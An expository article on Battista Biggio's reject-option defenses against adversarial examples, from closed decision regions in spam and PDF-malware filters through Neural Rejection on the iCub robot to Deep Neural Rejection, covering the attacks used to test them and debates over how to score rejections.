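# Battista Biggio's reject-option defenses against adversarial examples, from closed decision regions to Deep Neural Rejection

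## Adversarial examples and the first classifiers with closed decision regions, 2013–2015

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Examples include a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels, a spam email with a few words swapped, and a malicious PDF file padded with harmless content. One family of defenses adds a reject option, so that the model gives no label when no class has enough support. The hope is that altered inputs will look unlike the training data and be rejected. Battista Biggio and his colleagues used this idea in a spam and malware filter in 2015, then applied it to neural networks in Neural Rejection (2017) and Deep Neural Rejection (2019–2020).

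Biggio is a full professor at the University of Cagliari in Italy and a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Pluribus One. According to his own web page, he was attacking spam filters and malware detectors well before the discovery of adversarial examples, and his 2012 paper on corrupting a classifier's training data won a Test of Time Award in 2022 from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

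### Attacks, limits and thresholds

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cup with one of a dog, and the new label would not be an error. Tests therefore fix a perturbation size, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the summed squared changes), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, point out that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits lead to a slight blur over the whole image, while an ℓ1 limit leads to a few heavily altered pixels. They also recommend plotting accuracy against increasing ε, since the classifier that does best on clean data may be the first to lose its accuracy under attack. They call the plot a security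 evaluation curve. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still handles correctly under attack at a fixed ε, is one point on this curve.

What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker may change. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and any defense around it. In tests of a defense, a black-box attacker is one who does not know about the defense. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines black-box attacks more strictly, as those by attackers who know little or nothing about the whole system, and classes a range of attacks with intermediate knowledge as gray-box. Its white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense under test. Few real attackers know that much, but white-box tests are meant to measure the worst case.

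When a classifier's score is a differentiable function of the input, many attacks follow its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves the result back within ε of the original input if it has gone farther, and repeats. This procedure is now called projected gradient descent (PGD).

A classifier with a reject option assigns an input to the highest-scoring class only if that class's score exceeds a rejection threshold, θ, and otherwise rejects the input. Raising θ catches more altered inputs but also rejects more unaltered ones. The share of unaltered inputs rejected is called the false rejection rate. The defense depends on scores being low where there is no training data, which is often not the case in ordinary classifiers.

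### Why classifiers label what they have never seen

Training teaches a classifier to separate the examples it has. It does not penalize how the classifier labels regions without examples, so those regions go to whichever class happens to extend into them. Biggio and Roli trace these blind spots to the assumption, common to most learning algorithms, that test data will come from the same source as the training data. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, observe that a neural network with a fixed list of classes has to choose one of them even for an image that means nothing to a person. Low confidence does not reliably mark such inputs either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative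 ones into zero, almost always give high confidence far from the data.

To see the problem in one dimension, suppose class A has a training point at x = −1 and class B has one at x = +1. A linear classifier can use x as the score for class B. A classifier can instead use a radial basis function (RBF), exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from a stored training point and γ sets how fast the score falls with distance. With B's point stored and γ = 1, the two scores compare as follows.

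| Input x | Distance d from B's point | Linear score | RBF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | about 7 × 10⁻³⁶ |

The linear score at x = 10, where there is no data, is ten times the score at B's training point. A threshold cannot fix this. With θ = 5, the classifier would reject the training point and accept x = 10. With the RBF score and θ = 0.5, it accepts only inputs within 0.83 of the stored point, roughly from x = 0.17 to x = 1.83. That interval is a closed decision region, which is a bounded region around a class's training data. The classifier does not assign inputs outside this region to the class.

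Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, named the underlying property compact abating probability, meaning that the score for a class falls as an input moves away from that class's training data. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, proved that thresholding a sum of such scores with non-negative weights still yields a bounded region.

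Practical systems use the RBF inside a support vector machine (SVM). An RBF SVM stores some of the training points xᵢ from both sides of the problem and computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where yᵢ is +1 for points of the class and −1 for the others, training sets the weights αᵢ, and b is a constant called the bias. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, the paper behind Neural Rejection, count RBF SVMs among the models with compact abating probability. That needs a condition. Far from every stored point the exponentials vanish and the score settles at b, which is how Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that the region with positive scores is bounded if and only if b is negative. The toy example shows what can go wrong at b = 0. With both training points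 stored at equal weight, the score for B is exp(−(x−1)²) − exp(−(x+1)²), which is tiny but positive for every x above zero, however far out. A rejection threshold set above b closes the region again.

Even a properly closed decision region stops only some attacks. Many classifiers work on a feature representation, the list of numbers that a given layer of a neural network computes from the input. Melis and colleagues sort adversarial examples by where their features lie. A blind-spot adversarial example fools the classifier although its features lie far from all training data, so a tighter region excludes it. An indistinguishable adversarial example has features that lie among the training data of the wrong class. Redrawing the region does not stop it, and the remedy, if there is one, is to use different features.

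### The 2013 evasion attack

Biggio's group came to closed decision regions through its work on attacking classifiers with open ones. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past an RBF SVM, and they guessed that the SVM's nonlinearity made it hard to fool. Biggio and Roli later attributed the result to the attack, which they said suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov joined the team that built a better attack.

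In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues treated evasion as an optimization problem. The classifier's score g(x) is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker looks for the x with the lowest score within a maximum distance of the original file. The attacker minimizes the score instead of stopping just past the boundary because the defender could undo a narrow crossing by slightly moving the threshold. The search uses the gradient procedure described above, which works on both SVMs and neural networks as long as the score is differentiable. An attacker who cannot see the classifier trains a substitute on similar data, labeled by the real system if possible, and attacks the substitute.

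The difficulty is that following g downhill can strand the attacker in an empty part of the space, where the score is flat or means little. So the paper adds a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimizes:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n known legitimate samples, k is a function that peaks at each sample and falls with distance, h sets the width of the peak, and λ sets the term's weight. The term, which the team called mimicry, pulls the search towards regions dense with legitimate data.

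A small demonstration of the difference used a linear SVM trained on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell 3s from 7s. With λ = 0, the SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7 even though it hardly resembled one, because the attack only had to remove the features the SVM used to identify a 3. With λ = 10, the final image was a visible blend of the two digits.

The main test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, each described by how often about 100 keywords occurred in it. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. The team set each classifier to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake and counted the malicious files that got through. Adding five to ten keywords got a file past the linear SVM almost every time. Getting past the RBF SVM took somewhat more. Attackers working from a substitute classifier trained on 100 samples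 did slightly worse than those with full knowledge.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their score was nearly flat over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Good results for a defense may therefore reflect a failed attack rather than a secure classifier. With the mimicry term switched on (λ = 500), the search had a slope to follow again, and evasion rose clearly for the networks and also for the RBF SVM. Against the linear SVM, the term hindered the attack by making its path less direct.

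An attacker could evade a detector by moving a malicious file into a region of feature space that contains no data but that the classifier happens to label legitimate, or by making the file resemble legitimate ones. Enclosing the legitimate data in a closed decision region blocks the first method and leaves only the second. The paper ends by recommending this defense, because imitation may be impossible for a file that must still carry a working exploit. It also says the defense would probably cause more false alarms.

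### One-and-a-half-class classification, 2015

Two years later the group built such a detector. A one-class classifier, which learns from legitimate samples alone and flags everything else, already has a closed region, but it ignores what is known about real attacks and makes more mistakes on ordinary data. A two-class classifier has the opposite profile. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, combined them in two stages:

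1. Three classifiers score the same input. One is a two-class SVM trained on legitimate and malicious samples, another is a one-class SVM trained on legitimate samples, and the last is a one-class SVM trained on malicious samples.
2. A final one-class SVM with an RBF kernel takes the three scores as its input. It has learned only from the score triples of legitimate samples, and it compares its own output with a threshold to decide.

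The second stage encloses the legitimate class. An attacker can stuff an email with innocent words until the two-class SVM scores it as more legitimate than any real email, and on its own that SVM would accept it. The final classifier is fitted only to the triples of scores that legitimate emails produce, so a score far beyond their range counts against the email, as does an unusual score from either one-class SVM. The two-class score keeps the boundary sharp where legitimate and malicious samples lie close together. The design assumes that legitimate data is so rare in regions without training data that labeling those regions malicious adds few false alarms.

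For the spam test, the team used 5,000 emails from the TREC 2007 collection, each represented by the presence or absence of 500 words, and let the attacker change a growing number of words. They measured the average detection rate at false-alarm rates below 1%. Without an attack, the combined system did about as well as the two-class SVM, and the one-class SVMs did far worse. Under attack, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped sharply, while the combined system's declined gradually. On 2,000 PDF files with 114 keywords, the combined system did slightly worse than the two-class SVM without an attack and much better under one.

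These tests were fair by the standard of the time, since the white-box attacker followed the gradient through all four classifiers. However, an RBF score flattens out far from its stored points, the same condition that had made neural networks look safe in 2013. The team replaced the mimicry term with several starting points for the attack, which they expected to have much the same effect, but some of the gentle decline could still come from searches that got stuck.

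### The same design in image forensics

In *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) of the University of Siena tested the architecture with an attack that does not stop at a fixed limit. They trained the architecture to tell untouched photographs from ones that were resized, smoothed with a median filter or enhanced in contrast. They used 7,997 uncompressed photographs and 686 features that describe how neighboring pixels differ.

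Without attacks, the combined system performed nearly as well as the two-class SVM. The two-class SVM had an area under the ROC curve of 1, which means perfect separation of the two classes, on all three tasks, and the combined system had 0.99. On resized images saved as JPEGs at quality 85, the combined system was 88% accurate and the two-class SVM 90%, while the one-class SVMs reached 71% and 83%.

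Then the group attacked 100 manipulated images per task, altering them further so that they would be classified as untouched. When the attack targeted only the two-class SVM, every image evaded it but none evaded the combined system. When the attack targeted the combined system with full knowledge of it, every image evaded it. The attack keeps altering an image until it succeeds, so the amount of alteration it needs is a more useful measure than its success rate.

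| Manipulation | Mean squared error, attack on two-class SVM | Mean squared error, attack on combined system | Pixels changed, two-class SVM | Pixels changed, combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Median filter | 0.22 | 0.60 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Contrast | 0.27 | 0.43 | 12.3% | 15.1% |

Distortion rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, which is a real gain but from a very low base. Even the largest figure, 0.60, is an average squared change of less than one gray level per pixel.

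One component, the one-class SVM trained on untouched photographs, still rejected 77% to 99% of the images that got past the combined system, depending on the task. Barni and colleagues attributed the attack's success mainly to the two-class SVM, which the attack fooled by a wide margin. The final classifier's closed region, drawn in the space of the three component scores, evidently included photographs that lay well outside the one-class SVM's region around untouched images.

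## A reject option for the iCub robot's vision, 2017

The 2015 spam and malware filters used features that people had chosen, such as the presence of particular words. Image recognizers usually compute their features with a neural network. In 2017 Biggio's group applied closed decision regions to one such recognizer, the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot used as an open research platform. Melis and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to show that adversarial examples can fool a robot's vision. They considered this serious because robots interact physically with people, so a mistake can do more damage.

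Ambra Demontis, the study's second author, thought it very unlikely that anyone yet had an economic motive to attack a computer-vision system. She wrote in her doctoral thesis, *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), that the main value of testing such attacks was to reveal the conditions under which a system fails.

### How the robot recognizes an object

A person shows the iCub an object and names it. The robot finds the object in its camera image and crops the picture around it. A neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, then processes the crop. The system uses the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, as features. A separate, much smaller classifier predicts the object's name from those numbers. The person can correct a wrong answer, and the robot then updates the small classifier, adding a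 new class if necessary.

This division of labor lets the robot learn new objects on the spot without retraining the whole network, which it lacks the computing power to do. In *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets* (2015), Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues studied how many objects an iCub could recognize with existing networks. They also released the image collection that Biggio's group later used.

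The robot's original classifier used one linear function per object, trained to separate that object from all the others. It chose the object with the highest score, however low that score was, so it had the open decision regions described in the previous section. Because the network was fixed, any defense had to change the small classifier. Demontis notes that many applications have the same restriction.

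### Neural Rejection step by step

Biggio's group did not name the defense until 2019, when Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, called it Neural Rejection (NR). It works as follows:

1. The network converts every training image into its 4,096 features.
2. For each object, the designer trains an RBF SVM on these features. Images of the object are the positive examples, and images of all other objects are the negative ones.
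3. When a new image arrives, the network computes its features and each SVM gives it a score.
4. If the highest score is above zero, the robot gives the name of that object. Otherwise it rejects the image as a possible adversarial example or an unknown object, and it can ask a person for the right label.

With f₁ to f_c as the scores for the c objects, the classifier chooses the class k with the largest f_k(x), but only if f_k(x) > 0. Two sets of made-up scores show how this differs from the original rule.

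| Image | Cup | Plate | Sponge | Highest score wins | Neural Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 | Cup | Cup |
| B | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 | Cup | Rejected |

The ranking is the same for both images, so the original rule labels both "cup". But for image B, "cup" is only the best of three poor matches, so NR rejects the image.

The designer can make the rule stricter by lowering the bias, the constant b in each SVM's score, which has the same effect as raising the rejection threshold θ. If every bias drops by 0.5, image A's score for "cup" falls to −0.1 and the robot rejects that image too. If A really shows a cup, this is a false rejection. A lower bias also helps keep the decision regions closed.

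Melis and colleagues point out that when the robot asks a person for help, a malicious helper could give it a few wrong labels and corrupt what it learns. They left that attack for future work.

### What a new classifier can and cannot catch

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of laundry detergent so that the robot will classify it as a cup. The altered picture's features may land in an empty part of the feature space where the original classifier scores "cup" highest. Such a picture is a blind-spot adversarial example, which Melis and colleagues treat as a weakness of the classifier. NR rejects it because no stored training point is close to it, so all the RBF scores are low.

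But the altered picture's features may land among those of real cups. The SVM for cups then gives a high score, as it should, because it receives only the 4,096 features and not the pixels. Any boundary that excluded the altered picture would also exclude real cups. Melis and colleagues attribute these indistinguishable examples to the feature representation. To change it, the iCub's designers would have to at least retrain the network.

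How much a reject option helps therefore depends on where attacks end up. Melis and colleagues expected feature spaces with many dimensions or well-separated classes to contain large, nearly empty regions, and so many blind spots for a reject option to close. But most attacks published at the time were designed to find the smallest change that would cause an error, and such attacks can stop just past a boundary, still far from the other class's data. A defense that catches only these attacks could seem more effective than it is.

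### An attack that keeps going

The group therefore extended its 2013 attack, which seeks the most confident error within a fixed perturbation size, from two classes to many. The attack works on the difference between one class's score and the best score among the others:

Ω(x) = f_k(x) − max f_l(x), with the maximum taken over all classes l other than k.

In a targeted attack, k is the class that the attacker wants, and the attack makes Ω as large as possible. In an untargeted attack, k is the true class, and the attack makes Ω as small as possible, so any wrong class counts as a success. The attack searches using PGD with an ℓ2 limit. The chain rule gives the gradient by multiplying the derivative of the scores with respect to the features by the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels. This is a white-box attack on both the network and the SVMs.

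The formula does not include the rejection threshold. An attack fools NR only if a wrong class has the highest score and that score is above zero. Ω measures only the gap between two scores, and an untargeted attack can widen it by lowering the true class's score, which may leave the image in the rejected region. Some of the defense's success against small changes could come from this mismatch.

### The experiment

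The image collection, iCubWorld28, contains about 20,000 pictures that the robot took on four days. They show 28 objects, four each of cups, plates, sponges, soaps, sprayers, dishwashing detergents and laundry detergents. The robot has trouble telling one cup from another, so the group also made an easier set, iCubWorld7, with one object of each kind. For the attacks they used the first 100 images of each object, which gave training and test sets of 2,800 images for the large collection and 700 for the small one.

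They compared a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, and an RBF SVM with the reject option. They tested each against targeted and untargeted attacks with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 250. The paper's images are 128 by 128 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a perturbation of 250 spread evenly would change each value by about 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Biggio and Roli describe the alterations as barely visible even when the perturbation exceeds 150 to 200.

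The linear SVM and the RBF SVM without rejection lost accuracy at a similar rate as the perturbation grew. Switching to an RBF kernel helped little by itself, because a classifier that cannot reject inputs still assigns even regions with no training data to some class. With the reject option, accuracy fell more gradually in most tests.

For small perturbations, the accuracy of the version with rejection rose. Melis and colleagues' explanation is that even a slight adversarial change moves an image's features away from the training data into a blind spot, where the robot rejects it. When Sotgiu and colleagues tested NR again in 2019, they counted rejecting an unaltered image as an error and rejecting an altered one as a success. The 2017 rise makes sense only under a similar rule, where a picture of a cup that the robot rejects both before and after the attack counts first as a failure and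 then as a success. The gain comes from rejections, so the robot may not be naming any more objects correctly.

Larger perturbations move the image's features across the empty region and close to those of another class's training images. The score for that class then rises above zero, the robot accepts the wrong label, and accuracy falls.

On iCubWorld7 the group also tried a stricter threshold. They lowered the biases until each SVM's false negative rate, the share of its own object's images that it fails to recognize, rose by 5% on separate validation images. Accuracy under attack improved markedly, but the robot also got more unaltered images wrong. The stricter threshold is less worthwhile for a robot that is rarely attacked, because the extra errors occur even when there is no attack.

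The group also simulated a sticker attack by letting the algorithm alter only the pixels on a detergent's label. Demontis reports that an ℓ2 change of 290 was enough to make the classifier mistake one picture of laundry detergent for a "cup" when the attack could alter every pixel. Altering only the label required a change of 2,226, nearly eight times as much. A person would notice the altered label more easily, but an attacker could print it and stick it on a real object. The group did not make such a sticker and relied instead on earlier work by others, who had fooled classifiers with printed images and specially made eyeglasses.

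### Why the defense was only a mitigation

To find out why small changes to an image could make the robot misclassify it, Melis and colleagues altered each training image by an ℓ2 distance of exactly 10, once with random noise and once with adversarial noise. They then measured how far the image's features had moved in each case.

| Change to the image (ℓ2 size 10) | Average ℓ2 shift in the features | Standard deviation |
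|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial noise | 2.386 | 0.386 |

The adversarial noise moved the features about 108 times as far. Melis and colleagues concluded that the network violates an assumption learning algorithms depend on, that inputs close to each other have similar features.

Part of the ratio comes from geometry. An image of this size has 49,152 color values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one. Even a linear score would typically move about 220 times as far along its gradient as under random noise of the same size, so the ratio alone does not show that this network is unusually unstable. The group also did not compare the shift of 2.386 with the usual distance between two objects' features, so it is unclear how far the shift moves an image towards another class. The measurement does show why random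 noise is a poor test of a robot's security. Noise is very unlikely to hit the sensitive directions, which an attacker can find with the gradient.

It also explains why the group wrote that NR "can only mitigate this vulnerability." NR limits how far an image's features may lie from the training data, but it doesn't control how much the pixels must change to move those features into another class's region. The attacker has to change the image more than before, but the change can still be hard to see. A fuller solution would train the network itself so that small changes in the image cause only small changes in the features. Other researchers had proposed such a method in 2016, though they had tested it only on small distortions. Demontis took the result as a more general warning that using a pretrained network to supply features may be a risk in itself.

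### Rejection in "Wild Patterns"

In a survey soon afterwards, Biggio and Roli compared rejection with other defenses. They separated reactive defenses, which respond to past attacks, from proactive ones, which try to prevent future attacks. Some proactive defenses hide information from the attacker. Others follow an approach called security by design and should hold even when the attacker knows everything. Biggio and Roli put rejection in this second group.

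Robust learning, which belongs to the same group, trains the classifier for the worst change within a set limit. This leaves a wider margin between the classes, whereas rejection draws a tighter boundary around each class. Biggio and Roli thought that retraining a classifier on examples of attacks also worked mainly by closing blind spots, and could lead to tighter boundaries and more errors on ordinary inputs.

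They wrote that rejection on the iCub was effective only against small perturbations and somewhat reduced accuracy when there was no attack. They traced the remaining problem to the deeper layers of the network, which the defense leaves unchanged.

Even so, Biggio and Roli wanted more research on systems that recognize unfamiliar inputs. Designers can simulate the attacks they think of, but many of the most serious security threats are unforeseen. Biggio and Roli argued that learning systems should detect unfamiliar inputs as anomalies and ask a person for help when necessary. They saw this as a complement to formal verification and to defenses with mathematical guarantees.

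## Deep Neural Rejection and its faster version, 2019–2022

Neural Rejection examines only one late layer of the network. Sotgiu and colleagues considered this insufficient because even a small change to an image can give it late-layer features that match another class. In 2019 they introduced Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which examines several layers. An altered picture of a cat may have dog-like features at a late layer but still have cat-like ones at an earlier layer, and a classifier that receives both can reject the picture as inconsistent.

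### Ten bypassed detectors

Detectors had a poor record by then. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven recent papers. They simulated attackers who did not know about the detector, who knew everything about it, or who knew how it was trained but had no access to the trained detector.

One detector gave the network an extra output class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 change needed to fool it rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Of the ten detectors they tested, five added no robustness against attacks tailored to them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

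The hardest part of a tailored attack is choosing what to optimize. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often made a defense seem much more robust than it was. To attack one detector that was separate from the classifier, they combined the two into a single function with an extra output, which is the highest whenever the detector flags the image. An attack that raises the target class above all the other outputs then fools both. They urged designers of new defenses to run adaptive attacks as a first step, and Sotgiu and colleagues designed one for DNR.

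### How Deep Neural Rejection works

DNR adds four classifiers to a network that is already trained:

1. The designer chooses three layers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, Sotgiu and colleagues chose layers that produce 4,096, 2,048 and 512 features.
2. For each layer, the designer trains an RBF SVM to recognize the classes from that layer's features. Each SVM gives one score per class, which makes 30 scores in all.
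3. Another RBF SVM, the combiner, takes the 30 scores as its input and computes a final score for each class.
4. If the highest final score exceeds the threshold θ, DNR assigns the image to that class. Otherwise it rejects the image.

The combiner has to learn from scores like those it will receive in use, but an SVM tends to be more confident about images it was trained on than about new ones. The team therefore split the training images into three parts, trained the layer SVMs on two and scored the third, repeating this until every image had scores from SVMs that had not trained on it. They then trained the combiner on those scores.

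The made-up scores below are for two pictures of a cat in a system with three classes and θ = 0.3. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and truck.

| Image | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Combiner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaltered | 0.5, −0.2, −0.9 | 0.7, −0.4, −0.9 | 0.9, −0.8, −1.0 | 0.6, −0.7, −0.9 | Cat |
| B, altered | 0.3, −0.3, −0.9 | −0.2, 0.1, −0.9 | −0.8, 0.9, −1.0 | −0.1, 0.2, −0.9 | Rejected |

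Neural Rejection, which uses only the late layer, would accept image B as a dog with a score of 0.9. DNR's combiner compares all nine scores with those of training images. Few real dogs look like cats at the early layer, so the final score for "dog" is only 0.2, and DNR rejects the image.

The combiner's decision region is closed in the space of the layer SVMs' scores. When an image is far from the training data at every layer, each SVM's scores approach its biases, and DNR rejects the image only if no class's training images produced a similar list of scores. Barni and colleagues' attack had exposed a similar weakness in the 2015 architecture.

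DNR does not require retraining the network or generating adversarial examples for training. Most earlier detectors that used several layers needed such examples, which take a lot of computing to produce and require the designer to choose which attacks to imitate.

### The attack on it

Sotgiu and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the network and all four SVMs. Their attack minimizes Ω, the true class's score minus the highest wrong class's score, as in the untargeted attack on the iCub, but takes the scores from the combiner. It adds a line search to PGD. At each update it tries a small step, then doubles the step size up to ten times, and keeps the step that gives the lowest Ω. A long step can cross a flat region where a short one would stall.

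The team reasoned that raising a wrong class's score would move the image away from the rejection region. That often works, but Ω leaves out the threshold θ, so a low value does not guarantee success. For image B, Ω is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3, yet DNR rejects the image. If the attack replaced the true class's score in Ω with the larger of that score and θ, the result would be negative only when a wrong class beat both the true class and θ. The original attack may therefore have missed some adversarial examples that DNR would have accepted.

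### Results on digits and photographs

The team tested DNR on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They averaged five runs, each using 10,000 images to train the SVMs and 1,000 to test the defenses. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they raised the ℓ2 limit to 5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. They set θ so that each defense rejected 10% of unaltered images. SecML's *Deep Neural Rejection*, a tutorial for the group's open-source software, sets θ on the test images. A deployed system would have to set it on other images, so its false rejection rate could differ from 10%.

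Without an attack, the undefended network was slightly more accurate than either defense. Under attack, both defenses rejected more images as small perturbations grew but failed under larger ones, as Neural Rejection had on the iCub. Sotgiu and colleagues concluded that DNR "slightly outperforms" Neural Rejection. For ε between 0.1 and 1 on CIFAR-10, Neural Rejection rejected more images but was less accurate, so DNR's advantage there came from labeling more of the accepted images correctly.

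The group later reported exact accuracies and compared the line search with standard PGD, which uses a fixed step size. It also added ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. In the accuracies below, rejecting an altered image counts as correct.

| Data and ε | Attack | No defense | Neural Rejection | DNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | Standard PGD | 25% | 82% | 100% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | Line search | 20% | 60% | 71% |
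| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | Standard PGD | 38% | 43% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | Line search | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| ImageNet10, 1.0 | Standard PGD | 24% | 43% | 58% |
| ImageNet10, 1.0 | Line search | 23% | 41% | 55% |

Under standard PGD, DNR seemed almost unbeatable on the two smaller datasets. The line search cut its accuracy by 29 points on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 the line search was weaker than PGD against the undefended network and Neural Rejection, so neither attack is enough by itself. Using each defense's lower accuracy under the two attacks, DNR beat Neural Rejection by 10 to 14 points. These accuracies are still upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

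The perturbations that defeated DNR on almost half of the photographs were also tiny. Spread evenly, an ε of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 or 1.0 on ImageNet10 would change each color value by less than one level on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a comparison of eight detectors, tested DNR against attackers who knew the network but not the defense. At a false rejection rate of 10%, DNR rejected on average 67% of altered MNIST images, 34% of altered photographs of house numbers and 27% of altered CIFAR-10 images. One attack on CIFAR-10, which repeatedly followed the gradient and changed each color value by at most 8 levels, evaded DNR 96% of the time, so DNR was less likely to reject those images than unaltered ones.

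Sotgiu and colleagues had expected DNR to reject most attacks that ignore the defense. The comparison suggests that a strong attack on the network alone can move an image's features well into the wrong class's region at several layers. But the comparison used fixed settings for its SVMs, whereas Sotgiu and colleagues had tuned theirs, which may explain part of the poor result. Even so, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), the group's own re-evaluation, described DNR as a defense that nobody else had found vulnerable.

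### When a rejection counts as a success

Sotgiu and colleagues count the rejection of an altered image as correct, however slight the alteration. A system that rejects every image would therefore score 0% without an attack and 100% under any attack. The same rule helped DNR score 100% under attack on MNIST. DNR rejected 10% of unaltered images, so its accuracy without an attack was at most 90%, and the attack raised its score.

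Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, used a stricter rule. A detector succeeds on an image only if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A detector therefore gains nothing by rejecting everything, and its accuracy cannot rise as ε grows.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argued that even this rule is too generous, because it doesn't penalize rejecting a barely altered image that the system could have labeled correctly. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, a person may have to step in. They tested another defense, CCAT, on MNIST. It did well by the usual measures, with 75.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 and only 1.82% of unaltered images rejected. But for 99.3%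 of the test images, it rejected at least one version altered by no more than 0.02 per pixel. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could exploit such rejections.

Chen and colleagues proposed counting rejections as errors up to some fraction α of ε and as acceptable beyond it, then plotting accuracy for every α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's rule, and at α = 1 every rejection is an error. The rules treat the same behavior differently:

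| Behavior on one image | Sotgiu and colleagues, under attack | Tramèr | Chen and colleagues, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the original and every altered version | Success | Error | Error |
| Labels the original correctly, rejects a tiny alteration | Success | Success | Error |
| Labels the original and small alterations correctly, rejects larger ones | Success | Success | Success |
| Gives an altered version a wrong label | Error | Error | Error |

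Another approach is to give every rejection a fixed penalty. *ATRO* (2020) sets the penalty for a wrong label at 1 and the penalty for any rejection between 0 and ½. With no penalty for rejection, the system could reject everything, and at ½ or more, rejecting would have no benefit. In experiments with this kind of penalty, *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) found that a higher rejection penalty led to fewer rejections and more errors.

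Sotgiu and colleagues' rule suits uses in which a wrong answer is much worse than none, and Chen and colleagues agree that abstaining is often safer. Sotgiu and colleagues also plot rejection rates below their accuracy curves. Subtracting the rejection rate from the accuracy gives the share of altered images that DNR still labeled correctly, which the accuracy alone does not show.

Tramèr also found a way to check whether a detector's score is plausible. He proved that a detector that works up to ε can be turned into a classifier that works up to ε/2 without rejecting attacked images. If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within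 ε of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof shows that a claim of robust detection up to ε implies that a robust classifier up to ε/2 exists. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr found that the implied classifier would be far more robust than any known.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* reports that an attack in the original style left DNR with 75% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 255. If that figure were right, Tramèr's rule would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at 4 levels. Tramèr put the best known result on CIFAR-10 at about 79%, for networks trained specifically to resist attacks. DNR only added SVMs to an ordinary network, so a score that close to the record was suspicious.

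### FADER: fewer stored points, less gain in speed

DNR also requires a lot of computation to run. An RBF SVM compares each new input with all its stored training points, whose number is determined during training. Sotgiu and colleagues had criticized a nearest-neighbor detector for comparing every input with all the training points at several layers, but on CIFAR-10, DNR's combiner kept all 10,000 of its training points, and the layer SVMs kept another 15,555 between them.

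Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, replaced each SVM with an RBF network, a small neural network that computes

f(z) = Σ wᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − rᵢ‖²) + b.

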